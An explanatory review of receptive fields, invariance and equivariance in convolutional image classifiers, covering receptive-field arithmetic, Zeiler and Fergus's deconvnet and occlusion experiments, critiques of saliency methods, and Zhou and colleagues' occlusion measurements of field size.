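# Receptive fields and transformation invariance in convolutional image classifiers

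## What receptive fields and invariance are

A convolutional neural network processes an image in successive layers, applying the same small filters at every position within a layer. In an image classifier, the final layer assigns the image to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Between the pixels and the label, the network computes a very large number of intermediate values. Training, not people, determines what these values represent, so researchers have to take measurements to find out.

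Receptive fields and invariance are two common measurements that come from the study of animal vision. The receptive field of a value inside the network is the part of the image that can affect it. Invariance is how little the value changes when someone shifts, rotates, rescales or otherwise alters the image. Researchers usually track both from layer to layer.

### From pixels to a label

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer has a set of filters, or kernels. Each filter is a small block of weights, for instance 11 pixels wide and 11 high, and deep enough to cover all three grids. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number underneath, and adds the products and a constant called the bias. The resulting number is a *unit*, which belongs to one filter at one position. Repeating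 this calculation across the image gives a grid of units called the filter's *feature map* or *channel*. The next layer applies its own filters to the stack of feature maps in the same way.

Using one filter everywhere keeps the number of weights small. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun et al., 1998) describes LeNet-5, a digit-reading network whose first layer applies six filters of 5 × 5 weights to a 32 × 32 image. That layer has 122,304 connections but only 156 numbers to learn (25 weights and a bias for each filter). More importantly here, sharing weights means that if the image shifts, the feature map shifts by the same amount and is otherwise unchanged. A network without shared weights would have to learn the same stroke detector again at each location, which LeCun et al. pointed out would take a very large number of training examples.

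The network then applies a simple nonlinear function to the filter's output. Most modern networks use rectification, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear step, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single convolution, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

A pooling layer then slides a window over each feature map and keeps one number per window, usually the largest. This deliberately discards some information about position. Knowing that there is a corner at the upper right helps to recognise a seven, but the corner's exact coordinates vary between writers, and LeCun et al. considered them potentially harmful to recognition.

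Two settings control the size of each grid. *Stride* is the number of positions a filter or pooling window moves between one output and the next, so a stride of 2 halves the grid in each direction. *Padding* is a border, usually of zeros, added around the input to limit how much the grid shrinks. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of ten unpadded layers of 5 × 5 filters, which shrink a 240 × 240 image to 200 × 200 and so cut away 30% of it. An input n positions wide with p positions of padding in total, a filter k wide and a stride of s give an output (n + p − k)/s + 1 positions wide, with the fraction rounded down.

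The last few layers are usually fully connected instead of arranged in a grid, so each unit takes a weighted sum of all the units in the previous layer. The final layer has one unit per category, and the network labels the image with the category whose unit has the highest value. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, dates the success of this design to 2012, when an eight-layer network called AlexNet far outperformed earlier methods on the ImageNet challenge, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 object categories.

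Many experiments on receptive fields and invariance use AlexNet's layout. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used it for two networks, one trained on objects and the other on scenes such as bedrooms and art galleries. AlexNet's first convolution produces 96 feature maps of 55 × 55 units. The grids then shrink to 27 × 27 and 13 × 13, and the last pooling layer has 256 maps of 6 × 6. After that come two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each and the category outputs. In total, the network computes roughly 780,000 units for every image.

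### Where the term comes from

The physiologist Charles Sherrington used "receptive field" in 1906 for the area of a dog's skin where stimulation could trigger a scratch reflex. In 1938 Haldan Keffer Hartline began applying the term to single nerve cells in the frog's retina. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel then applied it to cells in the cat's visual cortex. They wrote in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959) that the patterns of light that best stimulate cells at one level of the visual pathway may not be the best at the next, and that the differences between levels may show what each contributes to perception. Almost the same rationale applies to studying receptive fields in networks.

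Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, defined a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina, or of the visual field, over which one can influence the cell's firing. They studied 303 cortical cells in anaesthetised cats, projecting spots, slits and edges of light onto a screen while an electrode recorded each cell's responses. They classed 233 of the cells as "simple". A simple cell's field is divided into adjacent regions where light either excites or inhibits the cell, and one can roughly predict the cell's response to any shape from a map of these regions. Many simple cells responded best to a slit of light in exactly the right place, and turning the slit by 5 to 10 degrees usually greatly reduced or abolished the response.

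The other 70 cells were "complex". Angle was as critical for them as for the simple cells, but position was less so. One responded to a vertical edge anywhere within a region about 16 degrees long. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that such a cell receives input from many simple cells with the same preferred angle and slightly staggered positions. Wherever the edge falls within that region, it excites some of the simple cells, which then excite the complex cell. They called the scheme tentative, but suggested that if complex cells fed a higher-order cell, that cell could respond to a whole form over a considerable range of positions. The brain would then not need thousands of separate cells for each form, one for every position.

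Most earlier network models of pattern recognition failed when a pattern moved or changed shape slightly. Fukushima (1980) gave this in *Neocognitron* as the reason for building the cortical hierarchy into a network. The neocognitron alternates layers of "S-cells", modelled on simple cells, with layers of "C-cells", modelled on complex cells. All the S-cells in one plane apply the same input weights at different positions, and a C-cell responds strongly whenever at least one S-cell in its area does. Receptive fields grow from layer to layer until each C-cell in the last layer covers the whole input. Fukushima knew that some complex cells receive input that bypasses the simple cells, but kept the hierarchy as a description of the main flow of information. Convolutional networks alternate convolution and pooling in the same way, and LeCun et al. credited both the neocognitron and the cat experiments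 for this design.

Receptive fields grow with depth in both the visual system and convolutional networks, but Lindsay notes that engineers built this growth into the networks. An untrained network with random weights has the same growing fields as a trained one. The shared growth is therefore not evidence that the networks work like brains, and a real test has to rest on similarities that nobody designed.

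### Computing the size of a receptive field

The *theoretical receptive field* of a unit is the image region that connects to it, which can be calculated from the architecture without running the network. Most researchers use *effective receptive field* for the narrower region where small pixel changes have a non-negligible effect on the unit. The *empirical receptive field* is the region where covering parts of real images changes the unit's response. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, use the terms differently. They call the theoretical receptive field the "effective" receptive field and use "receptive field" for the patch of the previous layer that feeds a unit.

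Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the theoretical size by working backwards from a single unit. Suppose that r neighbouring units in some layer contribute to it. Each of them drew on a window k positions wide in the layer below, and successive windows start s positions apart, where s is the stride. The first window covers k positions and each of the remaining r − 1 windows adds s more, so the width in the layer below is k + (r − 1)s. Repeating the step all the way down to the image gives

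r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁)

where kₗ and sₗ are the kernel size and stride of layer l. A filter of width k takes in k − 1 neighbours besides its first input, and the product of the earlier strides is the distance, in image pixels, between one neighbour and the next. Rectification works on one unit at a time, so its kernel size is 1 and it adds nothing. Padding does not enter the formula at all. Height works the same way as width.

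For the AlexNet-type network the sum runs as follows.

| Layer | Kernel size | Stride | Product of earlier strides | Pixels added | Field width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 32 | 51 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 67 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 99 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 131 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 163 |
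| pool5 | 3 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 195 |

The widths at pool1, pool2, conv3, conv4 and pool5 are the ones Zhou and colleagues list. How much a layer widens the receptive field depends on the spacing of its input units as well as its filter size. The 11-wide filters of conv1 add 10 pixels, while the 3-wide filters of conv3 add 32 because their neighbouring input units are 16 pixels apart.

### Locating the region

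Locating the pixels a unit connects to requires two more quantities. The effective stride S is the product of the strides of all layers up to and including the unit's own. The effective padding P is the sum, over the same layers, of each layer's left-hand padding times the product of the strides before it. Counting positions from zero, the field of the unit at position u starts at pixel S × u − P and ends r − 1 pixels later.

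In the AlexNet-type network, S is 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 at pool5. Only the later convolutions have padding. Conv2 has 2 positions on each side, equivalent to 2 × 8 = 16 pixels, and conv3, conv4 and conv5 each have 1 position on each side, equivalent to 16 pixels per layer. P is therefore 64. The leftmost pool5 unit has a field that runs from pixel −64 to pixel 130, so about a third of its width covers padding. On an image 227 pixels wide, only the third and fourth of the six positions have fields that fit entirely inside the image. In each 6 × 6 feature map, 4 of the 36 units therefore have fields without padding, while the other 32 apply the same weights to a mixture of image and padding.

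Receptive fields are harder to calculate in newer architectures because an image can reach a unit by more than one path. Residual networks (ResNets) have shortcuts that add a block's input directly to its output, and Inception networks run filters of several sizes side by side and join the results. Araujo, Norris and Sim compute size, stride and padding along every path. If all the paths have the same effective stride and the same centre, the network is *aligned*, and the size of the field is the largest size found along any path. Otherwise, there may be no single size. In one toy network with padding on only one of its two branches, one output depends on six input values and the next on five. Their software library checks for alignment as it moves back through the layers from output to input, so it never has to list every path.

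The path with the largest receptive field determines which pixels *can* affect a unit, but the fields along other paths can be much smaller. ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, has a theoretical field 483 pixels wide at its last convolutional layer. A signal that takes every shortcut passes through only two operations wider than one position, the opening 7 × 7 convolution and a 3 × 3 pooling step, so the field along that path is 11 pixels wide.

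### Fields larger than the image

Araujo, Norris and Sim computed the field at the end of the convolutional layers for a range of well-known classifiers.

| Network | Year | Field width in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (a 2014 version) | 2014 | 195 |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 212 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 483 |
| Inception-v2 | 2015 | 699 |
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 1,027 |
| Inception-v3 | 2015 | 1,311 |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 1,507 |
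| ResNet-200 | 2015 | 1,763 |
| Inception-v4 | 2016 | 2,071 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 2016 | 3,039 |
| MobileNet-v1 | 2017 | 315 |

All of these networks have an effective stride of 32, so their receptive fields differ in size mainly because of how many layers they have and where those layers sit relative to the strides. Accuracy tends to rise with field size, with diminishing returns, although MobileNet, a compact design, is an exception. The three researchers caution that a large field is not enough for high accuracy.

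These classifiers normally take images between 224 and 299 pixels wide, so the larger receptive field sizes are odd to interpret. In ResNet-50, with a 224-pixel image, even the corner units of the last grid connect to every pixel. In Inception-ResNet-v2, a 299-pixel image fills about a tenth of the field's width and about 1% of its area, and the rest is padding. Once a unit's field covers the whole image, every pixel is available to it, and a larger field size adds no information about which pixels it can use.

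A pixel inside a unit's receptive field may have little influence on that unit. With four layers of 3-wide filters at stride 1, the field is 9 pixels wide, and 81 paths lead from those pixels to the unit. From one edge to the other, the pixels have 1, 4, 10, 16, 19, 16, 10, 4 and 1 paths. If every weight were equal, the middle pixel would count nineteen times as much as a pixel at the edge, and the imbalance grows with depth. Training can also push weights close to zero, and rectification shuts off any path that runs through a unit at zero. It is therefore not very surprising that Zhou and colleagues measured pool5 fields of only about 70 pixels where the theoretical size is 195, or that Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found the effective field to be a fraction of the theoretical one.

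The theoretical size of a receptive field is a strict outer limit, because a pixel outside the field cannot affect the unit whatever the weights are. This limit is informative in early layers. For example, a pool1 unit with a 19-pixel field cannot detect faces 100 pixels across, even if the images that activate it most suggest that it does.

### Invariance, equivariance and selectivity

Knowing which pixels can reach a unit leaves open what the unit does with them, and in particular which changes to the image make a difference. Write x for an image, T for a transformation such as "shift one pixel to the right", and f for a unit or a whole layer. Then f is *invariant* to T if

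f(Tx) = f(x)

for every image x. It is *equivariant* to T if

f(Tx) = M f(x)

where M is a rule for changing the responses that depends on the transformation and stays the same for all images. If M is "change nothing", the second equation turns into the first. This is why Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, treat invariance as a special case of equivariance.

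A row of eight pixels can show the difference between equivariance and invariance. Suppose the row is 0, 0, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, a bright bar on a dark background, and the filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. After rectification, the feature map is 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, where the 4 marks the bar's left edge. If the bar shifts one pixel to the right, the map becomes 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0. The map as a whole is equivariant, and M moves every entry one place to the right. The second unit is not invariant, because its value drops from 4 to 0. The maximum over the entire map is 4 both times, so a unit that takes the maximum over all positions is invariant to this shift.

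Pooling over small windows falls in between, because some single-pixel shifts change its output and others do not. With windows of two and a stride of two (ignoring the seventh entry), the first map pools to 4, 0, 0 and the shifted one to 0, 4, 0. Shifting the bar one more pixel leaves the pooled map at 0, 4, 0.

Equivariance can also hold across a group of filters when no member of the group is invariant. For example, a network might have one channel that detects dark-to-bright edges and another that detects bright-to-dark edges. If we record the maximum of each channel, the row 0, 0, 4, 4 gives (4, 0) and its mirror image 4, 4, 0, 0 gives (0, 4), so mirroring the image swaps the two values. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) distinguishes two ways a network can learn equivariance, through features that are themselves invariant and through groups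 of features that exchange values, which tests for invariance in single units will miss.

Trained networks seldom satisfy either equation exactly, so researchers measure how closely they do. One recent method, *SEIS* (2026), compares a layer's responses before and after a transformation. Its equivariance score is high when the transformation preserves the information in those responses up to a linear change of basis, meaning each new feature is a fixed weighted sum of the old ones. Its invariance score is high only if the features also stay aligned with the originals.

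A high equivariance or invariance score does not by itself show that a network has learned anything useful. The raw pixels of an image are perfectly equivariant to shifts before any network processes them. Invariance is even easier to achieve. If a rectified unit has a bias so negative that its sum never rises above zero, its response is 0 for every image, so f(Tx) = f(x) for every image x and every transformation T. The unit is perfectly invariant but cannot help distinguish one class of image from another.

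Suppose a second unit responds with 9 to a cat, 8 to the same cat shifted, and 1 to a bus in either position. The shift changes this unit's response to the cat by 1 and the dead unit's by 0, so the dead unit ranks as more invariant if we measure only change. A meaningful ranking must also consider how differently each unit responds to the cat and the bus. That gap is 8 for the second unit, so the shift changes its response by an eighth of the gap, while the dead unit has no gap at all. Comparing the change with the gap also corrects for scale, since halving all of a unit's weights and its bias would halve its change under any transformation without making it more invariant in a useful sense.

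*Selectivity* is a unit's tendency to respond to some inputs and not to others. The cat's complex cells were both selective and invariant, since their responses depended strictly on angle but only loosely on position. In the neocognitron, one parameter sets the strength of inhibition, and Fukushima observed that raising it makes a cell more selective for its own feature but less tolerant of distortion, so the designer has to compromise. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, tested for both properties by comparing how often a unit fires on altered versions of its preferred inputs with how often it fires on inputs in general. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, point out that existing measures of selectivity give divergent estimates, and that researchers have drawn different conclusions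 about when selective units arise depending on which measure they chose.

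## Covering and transforming images: Zeiler and Fergus, 2013

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) was an early attempt to apply both kinds of measurement to one large ImageNet classifier. Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of images to find out which regions mattered, and shifted, rescaled and rotated images to find out how much the features changed. They also introduced a way of projecting a single unit's response back into pixels, which became popular but did badly in later tests.

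### The network

The network resembles AlexNet. It has eight layers and takes a 224 × 224 image. Layer 1 applies 96 filters of size 7 × 7 with a stride of 2, and layers 2 to 5 have 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters. Pooling, the fully connected layers (6 and 7) and the output layer are the same as in AlexNet. A unit's theoretical receptive field is 27 pixels wide after the convolution in layer 2, and 75, 107 and 139 pixels wide in layers 3, 4 and 5. A layer-5 unit's field therefore spans more than half the width of the image.

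Zeiler and Fergus chose the small filters and stride of layer 1 after visualising AlexNet, whose first layer uses 11 × 11 filters and a stride of 4. The visualisations showed aliasing in AlexNet's second layer, the distortion that arises when a signal is sampled too coarsely for its fine detail. With the new first and second layers, the true label was missing from the network's top five predictions for 16.5% of validation images, compared with 18.1% for their own copy of AlexNet.

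### Projecting a response back into pixels

The projection method uses a *deconvolutional network*, or deconvnet, which runs the classifier's operations in reverse. To examine one unit, Zeiler and Fergus ran an image forward through the network, set every other unit in that layer to zero, and worked back towards the pixels. The deconvnet repeats three steps at each layer:

1. *Unpooling.* During the forward pass, the deconvnet records where in each pooling window the largest value was. These records are called *switches*. On the way back it returns each value to its recorded position and fills the rest of the window with zeros.
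2. *Rectification.* It sets negative values to zero, because the classifier's own rectified features are never negative.
3. *Filtering.* It applies the layer's filters transposed, which in practice means flipped vertically and horizontally. This spreads each value over the inputs it came from, in proportion to the weights.

In the earlier example of a bright bar, the row 0, 0, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 gave the feature map 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, which pooled to 4, 0, 0. The switch for the first window records that the 4 came from the second position, so unpooling restores 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Rectification changes nothing. The transposed filter then turns the 4 into −4 at the second pixel and +4 at the third, which is a dark-to-bright edge at the left end of the bar. The right end is missing because it did not contribute to the response. Without the switch, the edge could belong in either of two positions.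 The switch's information comes from the image, not from the unit's value or the filter's weights.

Zeiler and Fergus randomly selected feature maps in layers 2 to 5, found the nine strongest activations of each map across the validation images, and projected each one separately. Layer-2 maps responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 had maps for textures such as mesh, and for text. Layer 4 was more class-specific, with maps for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had maps for whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs. The nine image patches for one layer-5 map seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed grass in the background, so Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the map responds to grass.

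Zeiler and Fergus took the variety among a map's nine patterns as showing its invariance. The variety does suggest invariance, but it is weaker evidence than a test that alters one image and compares the responses. If nine dogs in different poses all excite a map strongly, the map probably tolerates some changes of pose. However, a search for the strongest responses can't find the poses that produce no response. The sample is also extreme. A layer-5 map has 13 × 13 units, so it produces more than eight million responses across 50,000 validation images, and the figure shows only the nine strongest.

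### Shifting, rescaling and rotating five images

In the transformation test, Zeiler and Fergus shifted five images vertically, rescaled them and rotated them, each by varying amounts. They computed the Euclidean distance between each altered copy's features and those of the original at layers 1 and 7. They also recorded the probability that the network gave to the true label for each copy.

Small transformations had a large effect at layer 1. At layer 7 the effect was smaller and grew roughly in proportion to the size of the shift or change of scale. The network's output was stable under shifts and changes of scale, but it was generally not invariant to rotation, except for objects with rotational symmetry (the paper's example is an entertainment centre).

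The distances at the two layers are hard to compare. After pooling, layer 1 has 96 × 55 × 55 = 290,400 units, while layer 7 has 4,096. If every unit in both layers changed by the same amount, the distance at layer 1 would be more than eight times as large because it sums over more units. The typical size of a response can also differ between layers. Dividing each distance by the distance between unrelated images at the same layer would have corrected for both differences, and Goodfellow and colleagues had already included a baseline of this kind in their 2009 scores. The shapes of the curves are better evidence than their heights, because a change of scale multiplies every distance on a curve by the same factor.

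Euclidean distance also increases when features change only in position. The convolution and pooling in layer 1 each have a stride of 2, so shifting the image by four pixels moves the pooled maps by one position and otherwise leaves them unchanged, except near the borders. The layer 1 result therefore shows a lack of invariance but doesn't show a lack of equivariance.

Five images are enough to show that invariance to rotation can fail, since that takes only one clear failure, but too few to estimate how stable the network is on a typical photograph. The test also cannot separate the effects of architecture and training. Zeiler and Fergus trained the network on shifted and mirrored crops of each image and described no rotated ones, so the difference between shifts and rotations may partly reflect the training data. The version they published in 2014 leaves out this test.

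### Covering parts of an image

A classifier might recognise an object from its surroundings, for example a boat from the water. To check, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across an image and recorded three things at each position: the probability of the correct label, the most probable label, and the total activity in the layer-5 feature map that responded most strongly to the uncovered image. Zhou and colleagues later used occlusion to measure the size of single units' receptive fields, but Zeiler and Fergus were mainly interested in the classifier's output.

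In the first of three examples, a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the strongest map responded to the dog's face. Covering the face reduced both the map's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian". When the square covered the face but not the ball, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

The second image showed a car and was labeled "car wheel". The strongest layer-5 map responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. The third image showed an Afghan hound with people. The strongest map responded to faces, but the probability of the correct label depended on the dog. At some positions of the square, the network's top prediction was "mortarboard" or "academic gown".

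In two of the three images, the most active feature map was a poor guide to the decision. Zeiler and Fergus attributed this to the classifier's use of multiple feature maps. Layer 5 has 256 of them, and the later layers can give a very active map little weight for a particular class. As a simplified example, if the score for "car wheel" were 0.1 times the text map plus 2 times the wheel map, and the maps had values of 10 and 3, the more active text map would contribute 1 to the score and the wheel map would contribute 6. Inferring a decision from a feature map therefore requires knowing both what excites the map and what the rest of the network does with it. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged a related shortcoming of their projections, which show a single activation and not the joint activity of a layer.

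Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the classifier locates objects and doesn't rely only on the surrounding scene. The three examples support this for those images, though they don't rule out that context also contributes. They also took the experiment as validating the deconvnet, because covering the region shown in a projection sharply reduced the map's activity. This is good evidence that the projections show the right place, but weaker evidence about which pattern in that place the map responds to, since a grey square removes everything underneath it.

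### Masking dogs' eyes and noses

The network has no built-in representation of parts, such as a rule that a face has two eyes above a nose. Zeiler and Fergus asked whether it had learned something equivalent. They took five frontal photographs of dogs and masked the same part of the face in each, for instance every left eye. For image i, they subtracted the features of the masked copy from those of the original to get a difference vector εᵢ, and kept only the sign of each entry. They then compared every pair of images:

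Δ = Σ H(sign(εᵢ), sign(εⱼ)), summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

H is the Hamming distance, which counts the entries where two vectors differ. A low score means masking the part changes the features in a consistent direction from dog to dog. The reported scores are averages.

| Masked region | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
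| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

At layer 5, masking an eye had a clearly more consistent effect than masking a random region. The result for the nose is less certain because its error range overlaps with that of the random masks. At layer 7, the difference nearly vanished. Zeiler and Fergus suggested that the upper layers may distinguish between breeds, which would make the facial features that dogs share less important.

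There are at least two other possible reasons for the low scores at layer 5. Layer-5 features still have positions, so if the five dogs' eyes were in similar places in the frame, the masks would disturb similar units whatever they covered. Masking one fixed location in all five images would help test this. Masks that change very little also get low scores, because a feature that stays at zero in both images counts as agreement. Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014) provided stronger evidence in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* They found that a network's features locate parts much more finely than the size of their receptive fields would suggest. The features aligned objects of the same class as well as conventional hand-designed features did, and were better at predicting keypoints, which are marked locations on an object.

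### Whether the projections describe the unit

The deconvnet is closely related to the gradient, which measures how much a unit's response would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) showed that the two calculations differ only at the rectification steps. The gradient passes a signal back only where the unit's input was positive on the forward pass. The deconvnet passes back only positive signals, regardless of that input. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues combined both rules in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), and the resulting method, guided backpropagation, gives sharper pictures.

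Springenberg and colleagues also pointed out that the switches tie a deconvnet picture to one input image, so the picture does not directly show what a unit has learned. Their own network had no max pooling, and therefore no switches, and the deconvnet failed to produce recognisable structure for its higher layers.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tested how much of the picture comes from the chosen unit. They ran an image through AlexNet, kept the switches fixed, and projected back from the most active unit, from a different unit chosen at random, and from a random mixture of all the units in the layer. The pictures barely differed, particularly in the deepest layers. This undermines the grass example, because another active unit in the same layer might have given a similar picture of grass. To check, one would have to cover the grass and see whether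 the map's activity falls.

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained why this happens. Suppose we compare an image patch with many random filters and keep only those that respond positively to it. Each of these filters points at least slightly in the direction of the patch, so when we average them, the other directions cancel out and something close to the patch remains. Guided backpropagation performs roughly this average. So does the deconvnet if the network has max pooling, because the switches mostly lead back to positive responses. In both cases, the method partially recovers the input image even if the network has learned nothing.

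Their experiments agreed with the theory. In an untrained three-layer network with random weights, the deconvnet produced noise from a photograph of a tabby cat. After they added max pooling, it produced a recognisable cat. In a trained network, the filters removed some of the background, but the deconvnet's picture stayed almost the same whichever class they projected from. It also stayed almost the same when they imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda to make the network label it "busby", while the plain gradient changed a great deal.

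Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and found that guided backpropagation gave the same picture throughout. The plain gradient passed this test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can confound such comparisons, and reports custom tasks on which guided backpropagation and the plain gradient did equally well. That objection does not apply to Mahendran and Vedaldi's result, because they changed only the unit, not the weights.

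### Real patches and synthetic images

The image patches that Zeiler and Fergus printed beside the projections have held up better. Mahendran and Vedaldi noted that an image selected for exciting a unit strongly is informative about that unit even without a projection. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how informative such images are to people. Participants saw reference images for a feature map and chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time with natural photographs as references and 82% of the time with synthetic images optimised to excite the map as much as possible. Guessing would give 50%. However, the new photographs came from the extremes of the map's activation range, which made the task about as easy as it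 could be.

Optimised images can also mislead. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) gave a classifier a small added circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or an optimised image and sends the two along different paths. They could then make the visualisations show anything they liked, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The method also did poorly on a network that had not been modified. Through the first two thirds of the layers, an image optimised for a class produced activations about as different from those for real photographs of that class as photographs of unrelated classes did.

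Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing where a function reaches its maximum and minimum does not, in general, let us predict its values elsewhere. The top nine patches call for similar caution because they do not show what produces a feature map's moderate responses.

Researchers still use strongly activating images, although a person no longer has to look at them. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) describes giving them to GPT-5.4, with heatmaps marking the active regions, and asking whether a unit responds to one visual feature or several unrelated ones. Units that respond to several are a problem for any method that examines one unit at a time. In a small pilot, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared 100 random units with 100 features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's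 responses as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. An automated judge rated the autoencoder's features substantially easier to interpret. Four images generated for the same unit often emphasised different textures or object fragments.

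## Measuring receptive fields by occlusion: Zhou and colleagues, 2014

Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image mainly to see how this affected the label. Zhou and colleagues did the same to measure how much of an image a single unit responds to, and then to find out what it responds to. They were mostly interested in whether a network trained only on scene labels, such as "bedroom", also learns to detect objects, such as beds.

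### Two networks with the same layout

Both networks use AlexNet's architecture, so their theoretical receptive fields are identical, and any difference between the measured fields has to come from training. ImageNet-CNN was trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 object categories, and its top prediction is right for 57.4% of test images. Places-CNN was trained on 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories and gets 50.0% right.

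Zhou and colleagues first ran about 200,000 images, roughly half of objects and half of scenes, through both networks and picked the 100 images that activated each layer most. At pool2, ImageNet photographs made up 55% of the top 100 for ImageNet-CNN and 47% for Places-CNN. At the second fully connected layer, the shares were 78% and 24%. The two networks therefore have similar preferences in their early layers and more specialised ones in their late layers.

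They also simplified scenes by repeatedly deleting the annotated object whose removal least reduced the correct category's score, until Places-CNN misclassified the scene. The bed remained in 87% of the simplified bedrooms, the wall in 28%, and the window in 21%. Paintings remained in 81% of the art galleries. Objects clearly affect the output, but this test doesn't show which units respond to them.

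### Mapping the field

Papers on this topic often call a whole channel a "unit". Since the units in a channel share their weights, one map can describe them all, except near the borders. Zhou and colleagues made the map in four steps:

1. Run the 200,000 images through the network and keep those that activate the channel most strongly.
2. Make about 5,000 copies of each image, and in each copy cover a different place with an 11 × 11 patch of random pixels. The places lie on a grid with a stride of 3. (A 227-pixel image has room for 73 positions in each direction, or 5,329 in total.)
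3. Run the copies through the network and record how much the response changes for each position of the patch. This gives a "discrepancy map" for the image.
4. Shift each discrepancy map so that the location of the unit with the strongest response is at the centre, then average the maps.

The results, in pixels, are as follows.

| Layer | Theoretical width | Places-CNN | ImageNet-CNN | Places-CNN as share of theoretical |
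|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 | 94% |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 | 56% |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 | 53% |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 | 46% |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 | 37% |

From pool1 to pool5, the theoretical width grows about tenfold, but the measured width grows only fourfold. By area, the measured pool5 field is about 14% of the theoretical one. The two networks' measured widths never differ by more than 2 pixels, even though their late layers prefer very different images. Field size seems to depend mostly on the architecture, which the networks share, while training seems to determine what the field responds to. Both networks were also measured the same way, so the method could instead explain the similar sizes.

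Field widths vary a lot around the averages in the late layers. If the ± figures are standard deviations across channels and the widths follow a bell curve, about a third of the pool5 channels in Places-CNN have fields narrower than 52 pixels or wider than 92.

Zhou and colleagues assumed that fields are square, so each width is the side of a square. A channel that responds to horizons might have a field 120 pixels wide and 43 high, which has about the same area as a square 72 pixels wide but a very different shape. The width also depends on where one draws the edge, because the maps fade out gradually, and the paper doesn't give the cut-off. This matters even at pool1, where measurement and theory nearly agree. An 11-pixel patch overlaps a 19-pixel field from 29 positions along a line, so a lower cut-off could have produced a measured field larger than the theoretical maximum.

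### Naming what the channels respond to

Zhou and colleagues then used the fields to cut out the parts of each image where a channel was active. They showed the 60 strongest cut-outs for each channel to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. The workers named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that didn't fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. To catch careless answers, the researchers included three images in each set that did not activate the channel, and workers had to reject these before they could submit.

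A channel's *precision* is the share of images that fit its theme. About 60% of the channels in each layer had a precision above 75%, meaning that more than 45 of the 60 images fit. The published breakdown by type of concept covers only these channels, so it leaves out about 40% of each layer.

Among the channels that passed, those in pool1 and pool2 responded mostly to simple elements and colours, and those in conv4 and pool5 more often to objects and scenes. ImageNet-CNN had more channels for object parts, especially around conv4, while Places-CNN had more for whole objects, although it was trained without object labels. In Places-CNN's pool5 layer, 15 channels responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to different kinds of lamp. ImageNet-CNN had 15 channels for dogs, which fits its many animal categories.

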